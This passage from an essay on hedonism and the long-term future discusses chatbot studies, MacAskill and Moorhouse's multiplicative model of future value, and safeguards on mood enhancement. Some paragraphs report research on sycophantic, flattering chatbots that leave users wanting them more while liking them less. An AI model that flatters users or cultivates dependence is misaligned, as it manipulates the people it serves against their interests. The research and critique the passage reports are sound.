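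Yet people given the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They were also keener to have AI companions in future. Kirk and colleagues treat the sadness as a sign of wanting and the ratings as a sign of liking. By these measures, 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Giving 23 people a friendlier version instead of a colder one led to about one more person showing this pattern. The friendlier versions made no measurable difference to emotional or social health.

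Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting. Participants' sadness rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to finish a holiday without craving another. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want the AI more. Still, the fall in ratings is a direct reason to think that training on first impressions overestimates how much people will enjoy a product later.

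None of these systems made anyone blissful. On this evidence, drift would lead to more wanting without much more pleasure, which hedonists would dislike as much as anyone else. The effects were small and the trials lasted only weeks, so they can't show what decades of using such products would do. But a company that could adjust its customers' brains as well as its AI's replies would have the same incentives and a much stronger method.

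Companies could also use AI to lead people away from a future of maximal pleasure. Cheng and colleagues want developers to train models for longer-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. They doubt that competition will solve the problem, since flattery brings users back.

### Powerful people with a theory

A future of maximal pleasure could also come about because people in power wanted it. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future could look wonderful and still lose most of the value it could have had. They imagine a society of a hundred billion people who are all very happy, at peace and free to live as they like. On many moral views, a single mistake could make this society far worse than the best possible one, and the people living in it might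 never notice.

One such mistake concerns well-being. If a civilisation fills the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth, an objective-list theorist may say it has lost almost everything of value. But if only pleasure matters, a future full of friendship, discovery and art wastes resources that could have produced far more pleasure. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that often no option is great on every reasonable view, and they don't say which theory is right.

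AI could make such mistakes larger and harder to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that rapid AI-driven industrial growth could let people settle other star systems within decades, and that early decisions about who gets which resources could last. The first generation with enough power might also lock in values it had not thought through. For example, a ruler could order hedonium to be made everywhere after being persuaded by hedonism, or ban every strong artificial pleasure out of disgust.

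To show how one flaw could ruin a future, MacAskill and Moorhouse score it on several independent factors, each between 0 and 1, and multiply the scores. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on all of them is worth

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59*

where 1 is the best possible. If one factor, say autonomy, falls to 0.05, the value drops to about 0.03, although the average score is still 0.73.

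This looks like Smart's formula for Mill, except that pleasure can never score more than 1, so no amount of it makes up for having almost no autonomy. A hedonist will reply that the model is circular, since he thinks pleasure is the only factor and sees no reason to cap it.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also criticizes the model, arguing that it is a major mistake to score every factor above zero because we could easily produce futures that are worse than nothing. That seems right, and a galaxy with dolorium in it could be one of them. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, since multiplying two negative factors would give a positive score. The model would have to subtract the harm from the total separately.

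The results also depend on the number of factors, and nobody knows how many there should be. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03 with five factors and 0.001 with ten. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow, and might be much better than the world today.

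Even people who accept the argument may not know how to act on it. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his approach. He proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a temporary state from which society can steer itself towards a very good future, without first settling what that future is.

### Who controls the dial?

Letting each adult choose their own mood would prevent a government or an AI from imposing bliss on them. But people may choose badly when an option is pleasant. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Choosing well is even harder when people can change their mood directly. A medical report quoted by Turchin and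 a co-author describes how the woman with the electrode in her thalamus sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon demanded it back.

If her family had kept the device, they would have respected one of her wishes and overruled another. One compromise would be a delay, so that a person could ask for a higher setting today but get it only if they still wanted it next week. She could also name who should hold the device, as long as that person didn't profit from her use of it. The German patient had no such choice, because his doctor set the voltage. Individual choice also can't protect minds that don't exist yet, since whoever designs them will choose their moods.

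Society could also raise people's moods in small, reversible steps. This would catch unexpected harms, such as a treatment that stopped people noticing burns. But someone who feels wonderful may never want to go back, even if they have stopped caring about their children, so a technically reversible step can still be permanent in practice.

Periods of undrugged review are meant to deal with this. People might return to their old mood for one week a year, for example, and decide whether to keep taking the drug. The week would have to start after withdrawal had ended, because withdrawal could push them to continue. Even then, they might choose the drug only because ordinary life now seemed dull by comparison. For someone whose old mood was severe depression, the review would be cruel and her judgement during it unreliable. It would be fairer to ask people both on and off the drug, and to trust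 a decision most when they made it both times.

Alternatively, different communities could live in different ways, some with ordinary moods, some with a high baseline mood and some in bliss. Part of the future would then go well whether or not hedonism is true. Somebody would have to stop any community from taking over the others and check that people could leave. People in mindless bliss would have to be woken and asked whether they wanted to.

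A hedonist can object that each of these safeguards may prevent an enormous amount of pleasure. People who are free to refuse will often do so out of habit, and people who proceed cautiously may stop at the first setting that feels strange. Turchin and his co-author observe that societies usually cope with new pleasures by banning them or adopting milder forms, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people in a liberal future might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural. The loss could be large even within a single life. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he would really have made the trade, but they think other kinds of mind might be capable of far better experiences than his.

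The complaint is more serious if the safeguard is permanent. If people feel +10 on the drug and +1 without it, spending a week off it each year for review reduces their total pleasure by less than 2%. If civilisation lasts a million years, a century of caution at the start takes up about 0.01% of that time, though people who die during that century lose their only chance at the greater pleasure. A permanent ban could prevent nearly all the pleasure the future might otherwise contain.

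A compromise would be to share resources. Suppose a joule spent on ordinary happy lives yields a thousandth as much pleasure as a joule spent on hedonium. A galaxy of only ordinary happy lives would then contain 0.1% of the greatest possible pleasure. If a tenth of its energy went to hedonium instead, it would contain about 10%, a hundred times as much. A hedonist would gain far more from this split than from a total ban on hedonium, and a pluralist would keep nine-tenths of the energy for ordinary lives.
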